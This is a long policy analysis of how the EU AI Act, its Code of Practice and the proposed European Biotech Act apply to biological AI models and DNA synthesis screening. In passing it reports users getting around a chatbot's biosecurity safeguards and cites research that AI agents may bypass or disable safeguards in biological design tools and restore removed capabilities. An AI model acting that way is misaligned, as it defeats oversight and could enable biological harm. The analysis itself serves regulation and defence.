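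Hopkins similarly lists AlphaFold among models that developers often release as open source. That description fits AlphaFold 2, whose weights Google DeepMind put under a licence that requires only attribution, but not AlphaFold 3.

A non-commercial licence is good evidence that a model exists for research, but it rules out the open-source exemption. A permissive licence leaves the open-source exemption available but is weaker evidence of a research purpose. A developer that wants to avoid the Act's duties therefore has to choose an exemption before it writes the licence. If it chooses a non-commercial licence and then fails to prove that research is the model's sole purpose, it may end up with neither exemption.

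Charging money can also end the exemption. The Commission considers a model monetised if it is free for academic use but paid for commercial use, or if it is hosted only on a site that charges for access or shows advertisements. Developers can sell optional extras, including premium versions, as long as the open model stays free and usable without them. So if EvolutionaryScale changed the licence for ESM3 Open, that model could qualify even if the company charged for the largest ESM3. A paid hosting service for Evo 2 wouldn't affect its exemption, because people can download the model and run it for free.

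Two of the Commission's concessions are relevant to biosecurity. A developer can check users' identities before they download a model, provided that it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. It can use any personal data it collects for this only for security. Its licence can also include proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety. A licence that forbade work on biological weapons would almost certainly be acceptable, and one that required approval for work on certain dangerous viruses might be.

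These concessions are less useful than they sound. Every approved user must be free to pass the model on, so one of them could lawfully post it on a site with no identity check. Licence terms also won't deter anyone planning a biological attack, since they are already prepared to commit a far more serious violation than breaking a licence.

### The extra time for older models

ESM3 and Evo 2 were both released before 2 August 2025, so under Article 111(3) their developers would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other parts of Article 111 but not this deadline.

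Each developer's obligations by then would depend on its model's licence. The Arc Institute would need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary for Evo 2, as long as the model stayed outside the systemic-risk tier. EvolutionaryScale would need both of these, plus the documentation, the information for other companies and an EU representative.

The deadline depends on when each model was released, even if several models share a product name. The European Commission counts all versions from one large training run as the same model, so the Arc Institute could train Evo 2 further, release the result in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline. A new size of Evo 2 trained from scratch would not qualify. The ESM3 versions have separate training runs, so each qualifies only if it was released before August 2025. EvolutionaryScale would have had duties from the start for any version it first offered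 to EU users after that date.

Academic developers who argue that a non-commercial release did not place their model on the market may lose the transition period in Article 111(3), which covers only models that were already on the market. Suppose a university posted a genome model in early 2025, without any commercial activity, and began selling access in 2027. By that argument, it first placed the model on the market in 2027, so it could not claim the transition period. It could have claimed it if the 2025 release had been commercial.

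The Guidelines also relax the rules for older models. The European Commission will not require providers to retrain a model, or make it unlearn something, where this is impossible for past actions, where records of the data are missing, or where recovering them would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training-data summary. This suggests that the concession concerns copyright and record-keeping, so a developer would be unwise to assume that the Commission will not act against an older model that turns out to be dangerous.

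It is less clear what would happen if the Commission designated Evo 2 before August 2027. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, and it says in the Guidelines that a designated provider must comply as soon as it learns of the decision. But Article 111(3) postpones "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without excluding those in Article 55. The Arc Institute would have the better argument on the wording, since guidelines can't shorten a deadline that legislators set.

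### Duties that assume the provider is still in control

If a biological model did enter the systemic-risk tier, its provider would have to manage risks for as long as the model was in use. This is feasible for the largest ESM3 model, which people use through an online interface, because its provider can refuse requests, block accounts, look for suspicious patterns or switch off the service. The provider of Evo 2 can do none of this once someone is running a copy on their own computer.

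Qureshi and colleagues describe limiting access as a typical way to reduce misuse, but this is possible only before the weights are public. The Commission's power to order a recall has the same weakness, because a provider can delete its own download page but not the copies that an open-source licence entitled other people to make and share.

Providers of downloadable weights can still report incidents, but their reports are less informative. The Commission defines a serious incident to include a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider of an online service might find evidence of one in its logs, whereas the provider of downloadable weights would probably learn about it from the news. Article 55 requires providers to keep track of "relevant information", which can't sensibly include information they have no way to obtain. The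 duty to protect the weights against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

Legislators wrote in recital 112 that early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. In practice, a provider in the systemic-risk tier must do most of its compliance work before releasing the weights. It would have to test the model, decide what to leave out of the training data and perhaps offer the model as an online service first. If the remaining risk was unacceptable, it would have to keep the weights private. The Act doesn't forbid open weights in this tier, but the duty to mitigate risk could rule them out for a particular model.

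How far the provider must anticipate tampering is unsettled. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators addressed a similar question for systems that can produce sexual images of real people. They made providers responsible for foreseeable misuse that doesn't require "significant technical modification", and said that the measures expected after misuse should take account of open-source release. That rule was written for a different prohibition and would be a poor model for biology, because a risk assessment that left out fine-tuning would omit the most obvious way to restore the abilities that Evo 2's developers tried to keep out by omitting viral sequences.

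A provider also can't leave the tier by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission says that mitigations are a way of managing systemic risk, not evidence that the model has none. Filters on the online version of ESM3 would therefore count towards compliance, but wouldn't help show that the model falls outside the tier. Leaving viral data out of the training set is harder to categorise, because it changes what the model can do. The Arc Institute could argue that this omission limits Evo 2's capabilities, but the argument would depend on evidence that users can't easily reverse it.

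### The argument over open weights

Biology has stronger reasons for openness than a general liking for free software. Scientists need to rerun each other's work, and they can't do that if a company changes or closes the service they used. Many also need to adapt a model to their own proteins or organisms, and ESM-2 has 58 documented adaptations of this kind. Hospitals and drug companies may be unwilling to send patients' genomes or unpublished sequences to somebody else's server. Open weights also help safety research, since outsiders can test a model's safeguards without asking the developer for permission.

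Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing its code, and hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. In November, the company released the code and offered academics the weights. By then, researchers at MIT had nearly finished Boltz-1, an open model that they reported to be about as accurate, and they released it that month for anyone to use, including companies. Withholding AlphaFold 3 inconvenienced many biologists and delayed an open equivalent by about half a year.

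The main argument against open weights is that nobody can undo a release, so a developer who finds that a model is more dangerous than expected can't correct the mistake as they could with a hosted service. Hopkins argues that open release makes biological models more accessible and potentially more dangerous, and gives the example of a future model that could predict how to make the 1918 influenza virus spread more easily. The harm from one successful misuse of such a model could be far larger than the benefit to any single laboratory.

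Her example is about a future capability, and researchers disagree about how much current models would help an attacker. An open structure predictor such as Boltz-2 has major, well-documented uses, and there is little evidence that it makes an attack easier. The balance of benefits and risks could be quite different for a model trained specifically to predict how human viruses evolve, because far fewer scientists need it and its most useful abilities are close to the dangerous ones. Delaying such a model by six months might also be worthwhile if it gave governments time to improve vaccines or the checks on DNA orders.

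Under the Act's exemptions, the developer of a general-purpose virus model outside the systemic-risk tier could reduce its paperwork by letting anyone use and share the model. It would lose that advantage if it limited the model to academic research.

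## What does the code of practice require on biological weapons risk, and whom does it bind?

Article 55 requires providers in the systemic-risk tier to evaluate their models and mitigate systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts supplied the detail in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose AI models. The chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on biological weapons, is only for providers in the systemic-risk tier.

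### The definition of CBRN risk

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. The others are loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Appendix 1.4 defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A model can pose this risk either by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. A chatbot that coached a novice through laboratory work would meet the first condition, even if experts had known about the pathogen for decades. The second would cover a design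 tool too difficult for novices to operate if it helped a trained virologist make a pathogen more harmful.

Recital 110 of the Act gives only lowered barriers as an example of CBRN risk, and the Code adds increased impact. The Code also includes accidents, so its definition would cover a well-meaning laboratory that used a model to design something dangerous and then accidentally released it.

Hopkins associates the first half with chatbots and some biological models, and the second with biological models only. TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, makes a similar distinction in *AI and biotechnology*, treating the spread of knowledge through language models as a separate concern from the design of proteins or pathogens with biological models. The reasoning is that chatbots mainly make existing knowledge easier to use, while biological models can propose new sequences.

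The division isn't as clean as Hopkins makes it. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 could lower barriers too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general-purpose models could help sophisticated actors develop worse threats by optimising designs and combining tools. The Code doesn't assign either half to a type of model, so a signatory has to consider both.

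The Code also weakens the argument that misuse by one person isn't a "systemic" risk because the harm doesn't spread through the value chain. It repeats the value-chain requirement but still treats CBRN risk as systemic, and it lists the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. The Code can't settle what the Act means, but the Commission has confirmed it as adequate and so could hardly adopt the value-chain argument.

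### One assessment from start to finish

A signatory training a chatbot that will enter the systemic-risk tier first needs a safety and security framework, which explains how it manages systemic risks across its models. For CBRN risk, the framework must set out levels of dangerous capability, called risk tiers, and the safeguards the company would need at each. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reused the Code's wording on CBRN risk in an example framework for a hypothetical developer.

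Next, the company identifies the risks its model poses. For most kinds of risk, it can conclude that the model poses none, but it must take CBRN risk through the full analysis. It writes scenarios of how the harm might happen and gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, for example from past incidents or interviews with experts. Then it tests the model. The Code's examples include question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it.

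From all this the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but how much testing is enough remains a research question. In *New paper in Science* (2026), the European Commission introduces a paper on this question by staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, and acknowledges that the answer "is not straightforward".

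The company then compares its results with its risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. A company might put substantial help for novices in one tier and substantial help for experts in a higher one. The Code requires tiers for CBRN risk but allows different criteria for some other risks. It doesn't say where to set the tiers, so two signatories could judge the same ability differently. Each must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

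If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't release the model or continue developing it as planned. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards could include filtering the training data, blocking certain outputs, training the model to refuse, or initially giving access only to vetted users. They must withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. The Code of Practice encourages precise methods that reduce biosecurity risk without making the model much less useful for medicine, though it notes that these take more work.

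The company must also protect the model's weights against theft. At a minimum, it has to plan for theft by insiders and by a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This requirement ends when the company publishes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

Independent outside experts must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been assessed or that was on the market before the Code. The second is for a company that searches early for qualified experts, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. That company must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

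The company puts all of this in a model report, which the AI Office should have by the day of release. If the office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days after release, with an interim version in the meantime. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that reasoning no longer hold. The company must attach any reports from the outside experts, as far as confidentiality allows, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report every six months. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

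After release, the company watches for signs of harm. If it learns or reasonably suspects that the model contributed to someone's death, it has 10 days to send the AI Office a first report. For serious harm to a person's health, it has 15 days. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

Most problems companies find will be less clear-cut than a death. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, reported in September 2026 that some users had got around its biosecurity safeguards, including those meant to block access from certain regions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Anthropic described these users as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm.

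Under the Code, collecting information about such breaches is one way to monitor a released model. On these facts nobody was hurt, so the 10-day and 15-day deadlines wouldn't apply. Anthropic would still have to update its model report if the breaches seriously undermined its case that the risk was acceptable. The company would be the first to judge whether they had, which is harder than establishing whether someone has died.

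### Who has signed, and what a signature does

The Code is voluntary and creates no duties under the Act. A provider in the systemic-risk tier must meet Article 55 whether or not it signs. Kroet (2025) noted when the first 26 companies signed that signatories still have to comply with the Act itself. Signing gives a provider a simpler way to show compliance. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* that, for signatories, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

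According to the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory's CBRN assessment fell short of Article 55. But it would be awkward for the Commission to punish a company for using a method it had itself called adequate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The expectation of smaller fines has a basis in Article 101, under which the Commission takes commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets a fine.

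The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories on 9 September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. The list has shrunk since the launch. A company called Accexible was still listed in April 2026 but no longer appears.

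No well-known developer of specialised biological models, such as EvolutionaryScale, the Arc Institute or Basecamp Research, is on the September list. There is no deadline for signing, but these developers have little reason to sign. The Commission invites only providers of general-purpose AI models to do so, and signing would weaken the argument that a protein or genome model isn't one.

Signing the code wouldn't do much for biosecurity either, because its safety and security chapter uses "model" to mean a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. If EvolutionaryScale signed, the chapter would require nothing of it for ESM3 unless ESM3 was in the systemic-risk tier. Google has signed, but it doesn't have to put AlphaFold 3 through the CBRN assessment required for its leading chatbots. OpenAI doesn't have to do that assessment for GPT-4b micro, its protein-engineering model, unless the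 model is in the tier or is a version of one that is.

### Chatbots that operate biological tools

The Code could still cover biological tools indirectly, through chatbots that use them. If a user asked for a protein that binds to a particular target, the chatbot could choose a design program, prepare the input, run the program and explain the result. The Frontier Model Forum cites an assessment by Jeffrey Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who found that AI agents built on language models can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

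The safety and security chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but it doesn't support testing a chatbot in isolation. Samwald and colleagues write in a recital that an assessment should consider other software into which the model may be integrated, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. They also list access to tools, including other AI models, as a possible source of risk.

Appendix 3.2, on how to test models, has the firmest wording. Signatories must match the model's expected context of use, for example by giving it equivalent access to tools. They must consider the integrations they plan, as well as existing integrations of similar models if they know of them and can't rule out that their own model will be used the same way. They must also match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. A competent attacker would connect a chatbot to any useful tools, so testing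 it without any would be hard to defend.

The table shows how far this goes, assuming that the biological tool is not itself in the systemic-risk tier.

| Who runs the biological tool? | Does the Code call for an assessment? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot in the tier, through a connection its provider built | Yes; the provider should test the chatbot with equivalent tool access |
| A chatbot in the tier, through another company's product | Yes, if the provider could reasonably foresee the integration |
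| A chatbot in the tier, on a user's own computer with a downloaded tool | Probably, if a capable attacker would do the same |
| A chatbot outside the tier | No |
| A person, without a chatbot | No |

The Code doesn't name any of the hundreds of biological tools that exist. In the third case, a provider could therefore test its chatbot with a few of them, or with a general ability to write and run code, and argue that this represents the rest. Whether that is good enough depends on which tools the provider picks.

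Giving a released chatbot new tools can also require a new assessment. For example, if a company connects the chatbot to a protein design program, and this seriously weakens the company's case that the risk is acceptable, it must repeat the full assessment and update the model report before offering the connection to customers.

Even in the first three rows, the provider assesses only the risk that stems from the chatbot. If an expert could get the same dangerous design from Evo 2 without the chatbot, the provider can reasonably say that its product added little. It has no duty to examine Evo 2 itself. The assessment is therefore better suited to novices who couldn't have used Evo 2 alone, whom the first half of the CBRN definition covers.

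The provider's safeguards have the same limit. The provider can train the chatbot to refuse certain tasks, log the tools it runs, or require a person to approve risky steps, but none of these measures changes the tool itself. If the same user runs the tool directly on their own computer, the Code doesn't require anyone to have considered what might happen.

The Frontier Model Forum draws on experiments by Casey Barkan and colleagues at RAND to argue that safeguards built into a biological design tool are unlikely to be enough alone, because an AI agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. It also warns that chatbots could help users restore abilities that a tool's developers had deliberately left out. A signatory may therefore have to check whether its chatbot can undo the precautions in Evo 2, even though the Arc Institute has no duty under the Code to check how easily anyone can undo them.

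It is uncertain how well companies can do any of this. The Frontier Model Forum lists testing chatbots together with biological tools as future work. It thinks companies should monitor tool use differently from conversation, because the warning signs may be spread across many small steps rather than appear in any single answer. It also says developers of leading models cannot monitor the wider range of biological tools. That view suits its members, but it is correct, because many of those tools run on users' own computers.

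The Code stresses cooperation with licensees and with companies that modify a model or build on it. It doesn't mention the developers of the tools that a model uses, who know most about what those tools can do.

### Was the Code written for chatbots?

Much of the safety and security chapter is written for models that people can talk to. In the model report, a signatory must list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions and provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. Outside evaluators are to get the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that some chatbots produce before they answer. Evo 2 works with DNA sequences and has no topics to refuse, no system prompt and no chain of thought.

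Not all of the testing methods work for biological models. Question sets don't work on Evo 2, and an uplift study of novices would reveal little about a tool that novices can't operate. The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, but Ruiz Serra and colleagues documented a lack of accepted tests, so the developer of a biological model could meet that standard and still learn very little about the model's risks.

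The usual reply is that the definition of CBRN risk covers what a model might enable, regardless of how the model works, so a DNA sequence that made an attack worse would count just as much as a paragraph of advice. The rest of the chapter also has some flexibility. Evaluations must use the types of data relevant to the risk, which for Evo 2 would be DNA. Signatories must provide a chain of thought only "if available". The testing methods and safety measures listed are examples, and at least two of the measures, filtering the training data and staging access, suit biological models well. Small companies may send a less detailed model report and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

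That reply is right about the definition, and it would matter if a biological model ever entered the tier. The Commission could then ask for a CBRN assessment of a model such as Evo 2 without a new code. Some of the requirements would be more valuable for biological models than for chatbots. Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that neither weights nor training code are public for nearly half of the biological models they surveyed, which makes those models hard for outsiders to check. The Code would oblige a signatory to give qualified outsiders access.

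But a neutral definition of risk doesn't widen the group of models that signatories must assess. Qureshi and colleagues see a clear intent in the Code to mitigate risks like those ESM3 poses, but the Code is weak evidence of what legislators intended, because independent experts finished it a year after the Act became law. The Code is also guidance on Article 55, which applies only to models in the tier, and the experts had no power to change that.

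## Would the proposed European Biotech Act close the gap?

The AI Act was the only EU text to deal with biological models until 16 December 2025, when the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, COM(2025) 1022. *European biotech act* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a framework for making European health biotechnology more competitive, with simpler procedures, easier access to finance and support for manufacturing. One chapter covers preventing the misuse of biotechnology. It would introduce common EU rules on synthesis screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA and the customers who place them.

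The chapter's binding duties would fall on suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it. Those duties would not require the developers of ESM3 or Evo 2 to test their models or restrict access to them. A new group of experts would monitor AI models used in biology.

### What suppliers of DNA would have to do

The duties depend on a category called "biotechnology products of concern". It covers goods, services and technologies, including software, only if they have significant potential for biological misuse and are listed in Annex I. The recitals give as examples certain "sequences of concern" and benchtop machines that can make them. The Commission intends the list to cover only the products with the highest risk of misuse and the worst consequences.

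Article 43 would allow only people with a legitimate need to receive, import or use a listed product. It would also protect against misuse abroad, because a European supplier couldn't send a listed product to someone outside the EU without such a need.

Most customers would notice little, because an order such as the DNA for an industrial enzyme is unlikely to include a sequence of concern. But a virologist who orders part of a listed pathogen's genome for vaccine research would have to prove her identity, name her institution, document its legitimacy and explain what she wants the sequence for. The supplier would then judge whether her need was real, using evidence such as her publications, her laboratory's facilities and any earlier orders that suppliers had refused.

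If the company had reasonable grounds to doubt her intentions, it would have to refuse the order and report it within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to the police. Grounds for suspicion include an affiliation that nobody can verify and a stated use that doesn't match the customer's job. The company would also have to keep records of its transactions for three years.

A returning customer would face fewer checks. If the company had carried out an equivalent verification in the past five years, and the new order didn't differ significantly in nature or scale, the company would only have to record the transaction. This would save work for companies and laboratories, but a customer's intentions could change in that time.

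The articles on sales don't separately require companies to screen every sequence. They don't need to, because a company can't know whether the customer checks apply until it has compared the order with the list. Spelling out the duty would still help, because as drafted, a company that never screened its orders would break the law only when it supplied a listed sequence without checking the customer, and an inspector might find that hard to discover.

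The same rules would apply to people who aren't in business. A university laboratory that sent a listed sequence to another university, even for free, would have to check the recipient. It could share the sequence with a colleague employed by the same university without those checks.

Owners of benchtop synthesis machines can make DNA without placing an order, so Article 45 would require any such machine supplied in the EU to contain a mechanism that screens for sequences of concern. The machine couldn't store the database of those sequences unencrypted or in a way that let users extract it, because the database would be useful to an attacker.

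Article 45 leaves out several things a manufacturer would need to know. It doesn't explicitly require the machine to stop when it finds a match. This is probably an oversight, because screening would be pointless if the machine could recognise a dangerous sequence and print it anyway. The article also doesn't specify who must keep the database up to date. The rule applies to machines "made available in the Union", so it appears to exclude those that laboratories already own.

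The duties would fall as follows:

| Who | What the proposal would require |
|---|---|
| A company that sells synthetic DNA | Check customers for listed sequences, refuse and report suspicious orders, keep records |
| A company that sells listed benchtop machines | Check buyers in the same way, and supply only machines with a screening mechanism |
| An online marketplace | Have procedures to detect suspicious transactions, refuse them and report them |
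| A university that sends a listed sequence to another institution | Check the recipient as a company would |
| The developer of ESM3, Evo 2 or RFdiffusion | None of the above, unless Annex I listed its software |

National authorities would enforce these rules, whereas the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Each member state would need an inspection authority that can demand records, visit premises and make test purchases, including online. It would also have to arrange risk-based audits of suppliers. The Commission could support and monitor this work, for example by requesting information or running training exercises.

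Member states would set the penalties and could fine a business up to 5% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. Article 101 of the AI Act sets a lower percentage for model providers, 3%, but allows fines of up to €15 million where that is higher. A DNA supplier with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €100,000 under the Biotech Act provision, while a model provider of the same size would risk up to €15 million under the AI Act.

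In the recitals, the Commission reports that industry, including smaller companies, has asked for an EU framework. The Commission argues that differing national requirements add costs, especially for suppliers with strong security, and may distort competition. Suppliers that screen orders pay for checks that some competitors skip, and may lose customers who dislike the questions. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, so a legal duty would cost them less than it would cost competitors that don't screen.

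### Screening works whatever tool made the design

A biological design tool produces information. To make a designed protein or genome, someone normally has to obtain the DNA that encodes it, which a supplier can refuse to provide.

Screening avoids nearly every difficulty in applying the AI Act to biology. The supplier doesn't need to know whether the customer used Evo 2, a narrow tool such as RFdiffusion, a chatbot operating either of them, or no AI at all. It doesn't matter whether the model is general-purpose, how much compute its developer used, or whether a protein sequence counts as language. Screening also works on designs from models whose weights are already public, which developers couldn't recall even if a later law required it.

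However, screening only works if the supplier recognises a dangerous sequence. Screening software has traditionally compared orders with databases of known sequences. AI tools can propose proteins that may work like a known one but have a quite different sequence, which can make them harder to spot.

A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening software missed some sequences of this kind. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on updates, which caught most but not all of the sequences judged likely to work. These results show that screening can improve once someone finds a weakness, and that people need to keep looking for weaknesses. The team put the most sensitive details under controlled access. Its tests were computational, so they don't show how many of the redesigned proteins would actually have functioned.

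The Biotech Act would add a legal version of this problem. The duty to check a customer applies only to listed products, so its scope depends on how Annex I describes a sequence of concern. If the description required close similarity to known sequences, a redesigned one could fall outside it, and the supplier would have no duty under Article 44 to investigate, even if its software flagged the order. A description that included what a sequence does would cover more sequences, but suppliers would find it harder to apply because predicting function from sequence is difficult.

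The Commission could adjust the list, its thresholds and its technical parameters through delegated acts. This is quicker than amending the regulation but still much slower than updating software. It would be sensible for the annex to set an aim and leave the detailed method to standards that experts can revise often.

Screening also does nothing about AI assistance that never leads to a DNA order, such as a chatbot's advice on handling an existing pathogen. The AI Act's duties on the most capable chatbots are more useful here. The Biotech Act would also not cover an order placed with a supplier outside the EU for delivery outside the EU, even if the buyer used a European model.

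### The proposal puts AI models under watch

In recitals 102 to 104, the Commission says that AI systems and general-purpose AI models can lower the barrier to biological misuse, a risk the AI Act is meant to mitigate. It says that other models used in biology, which the AI Act doesn't cover, can also pose risks, including "systemic biological risks", and can help people develop new and more dangerous threats.

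Recital 98 calls for a proportionate framework to limit the misuse of dual-use research, including AI models used in biology. But Articles 43 to 46, which set out the duties on supply and reporting, place none on the developers of these models.

Instead, Article 52 would create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity. The Commission would appoint independent scientists to it for their expertise in biosecurity, biodefence and AI. The group would monitor the capabilities and risks of AI models in biology throughout their life cycle, help prepare EU guidance and best practices for them, and advise on updates to Annex I. Ruiz Serra and colleagues recommended a similar independent group in their study for the Joint Research Centre.

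The group's formal tool would be a "qualified alert", a term the Commission borrowed from the AI Act. What happens next depends on the model:

- If the AI Act covers the model, the group would inform that Act's scientific panel, which could alert the AI Office. That could lead to a designation that binds the developer.
- If the AI Act doesn't cover the model, the group would alert the Commission directly. The recitals mention "ensuring necessary risk mitigation measures are taken", but they don't identify anyone who must take them.

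Only the second route matters for the gap, and it is the weaker of the two. The proposal's closing recitals list the powers the Commission would receive to adopt implementing and delegated acts. These include a power to amend Annex I, but none to impose safeguards on AI models. So if the group raised an alert about a narrow tool for designing viral proteins, the Commission could talk to the developer, publish guidance or propose legislation. A responsible developer would probably cooperate, but a developer that refused would not break any of the chapter's rules on supply and reporting.

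The group would also have to decide what counts as a "biological systemic risk", because Article 2 of the proposal doesn't define the term and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk applies only to general-purpose models. It would also lack established tests, since Ruiz Serra and colleagues found none that measure misuse reliably. The recitals describe the group as working closely with scientists and companies. That may be enough for Evo 2, whose developers published its weights and data, but the group could examine a model that a company keeps private only if the company agreed.

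If the Centre for Future Generations is right that the AI Act doesn't cover risk assessments by developers of biological tools, an advisory group that monitors these developers would be better than nothing, but the assessments would remain voluntary.

Monitoring has some value because no public body in the EU has the specific job of following biological models, and officials can't write good rules for risks they don't understand. An alert from respected scientists would also make it politically harder for the Commission to do nothing.

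### What the recitals suggest about the AI Act

The recitals are also evidence of how the Commission reads the AI Act. The Commission describes "AI models in biological applications" as including both specialised tools and "more general models trained on large datasets of biological sequences", which others can adapt for many tasks. The first group plainly includes RFdiffusion, and the second sounds very much like ESM3 and Evo 2. Since recital 102 defines the whole category as models that the AI Act doesn't cover, the Commission seems to concede that even the broad biological models are outside it.

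The drafting is too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion. Article 52 uses the same label without limiting it to models outside the AI Act. It also refers to AI models "as described in" that Act, which defines general-purpose AI models but does not separately define AI models. Recital 104 allows for models that the AI Act covers and that pose systemic biological risks, though these could be chatbots. Article 33, on training data, refers to "general-purpose models relevant for biological, biomedical or biomanufacturing use cases". The Commission evidently thinks that a model can be both general-purpose and useful in biology, but a chatbot would also fit that description.

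The recitals would have little weight in court. They belong to a proposal that legislators may change, and Article 1(6) makes the Biotech Act "without prejudice" to the AI Act. A recital in a later law also can't narrow the AI Act's definition in Article 3(63). The recitals are more informative about enforcement policy, because they agree with the Guidelines' emphasis on language. A developer of a protein model could reasonably take some comfort from them.

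### Could the Commission list design software?

The Biotech Act could bind developers in one way without any change to its text. Its definition of a biotechnology product of concern expressly includes software, and Article 43(2) would let the Commission add categories to Annex I by delegated act. The Commission could try to add biological design tools that meet some measure of danger.

Because "making available" includes free supply, the Arc Institute would have to check the identity and legitimate need of everyone who downloaded a listed version of Evo 2, as would anyone who passed a copy to a person at another institution. The Commission also states in the recitals that members of the public shouldn't receive listed products. A permissive open-source licence would then be of little use. The provider of the largest ESM3 model could comply much more easily by checking users when they open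 an account.

Even so, listing a model would only control who gets it. Unlike Article 55 of the AI Act, it wouldn't require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities or build in safeguards. But the Commission could list models that aren't general-purpose, including hazardous single-task tools that the AI Act doesn't cover under any interpretation.

It is doubtful whether the Commission could lawfully do this. The definition refers to software that comes from applying science and technology to living things or to their "parts, products or models". A model trained on genomes arguably fits, since a genome is part of an organism, but the phrase could equally mean software that controls laboratory equipment. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only the non-essential elements of a law, and ending open access to a class of scientific software looks like a decision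 for Parliament and the Council. The Commission also discussed AI models separately in the recitals, where it wrote about monitoring and alerts and did not suggest that it planned to list them.

The Commission could probably add a narrow category of software closely tied to sequences of concern, but it would probably face a serious legal challenge if it listed broad models such as Evo 2. In either case, Parliament or the Council could object to the delegated act. If legislators want the Commission's power to cover AI models, or to exclude them, they would do well to say so while the text can still be amended.

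### The same proposal promotes biological AI

The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*, an official summary of the proposal, lists making AI easier to use in biotechnology and preventing misuse as two specific objectives, and the proposal has a separate chapter on the first.

Under Article 31, the European Medicines Agency would publish non-binding guidance on using AI to develop medicines, from early laboratory research to monitoring after approval. A company that designed a drug candidate with ESM3 could consult the guidance to learn how regulators expect it to use such tools. The guidance would have to be consistent with the AI Act, but it would concern reliable medicines and have little to do with weapons.

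Article 32 would support trusted environments for testing innovations that use AI, such as new gene therapies. Projects the Commission recognises would gain access to the proposal's support measures and would have to share results that could inform standards. The lack of good tests is a major obstacle to judging biological models, so these environments could also help assess the models' safety, although the article focuses on whether innovations work and are safe for patients.

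Article 33 would give similar support to projects that clean, label and organise biological datasets for training AI, including large-scale models. Holders of the improved datasets would have to make them available on fair terms to researchers, small companies and public institutions. If Epoch AI is right that biological AI is limited more by data than by computing, this support could do more for future models than subsidised computing would.

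The article sets no specific condition on data about dangerous pathogens, although leaving such data out of training is one of the few precautions that developers of biological models have taken. Most of the datasets would presumably be harmless, and researchers need good data on viruses to make vaccines. But a programme that curates training data is an obvious place to decide which data needs controlled access, and the Commission could easily attach a condition to a project's recognition.

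The proposal also offers support for defences. Its planned "Biothreat Radar" would include projects that detect new or engineered pathogens without knowing in advance what to look for. Projects could also qualify by developing ways to detect genetic engineering or by helping to prevent misuse, which might well include building misuse tests for biological models. Like screening, these measures help whichever model an attacker used, but they depend on someone applying and on funding being available.

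### Where the negotiations stand

Parliament and the Council must both approve the Biotech Act. The December 2025 package also included a directive on genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. That directive has moved faster, and its progress can be mistaken for the Act's.

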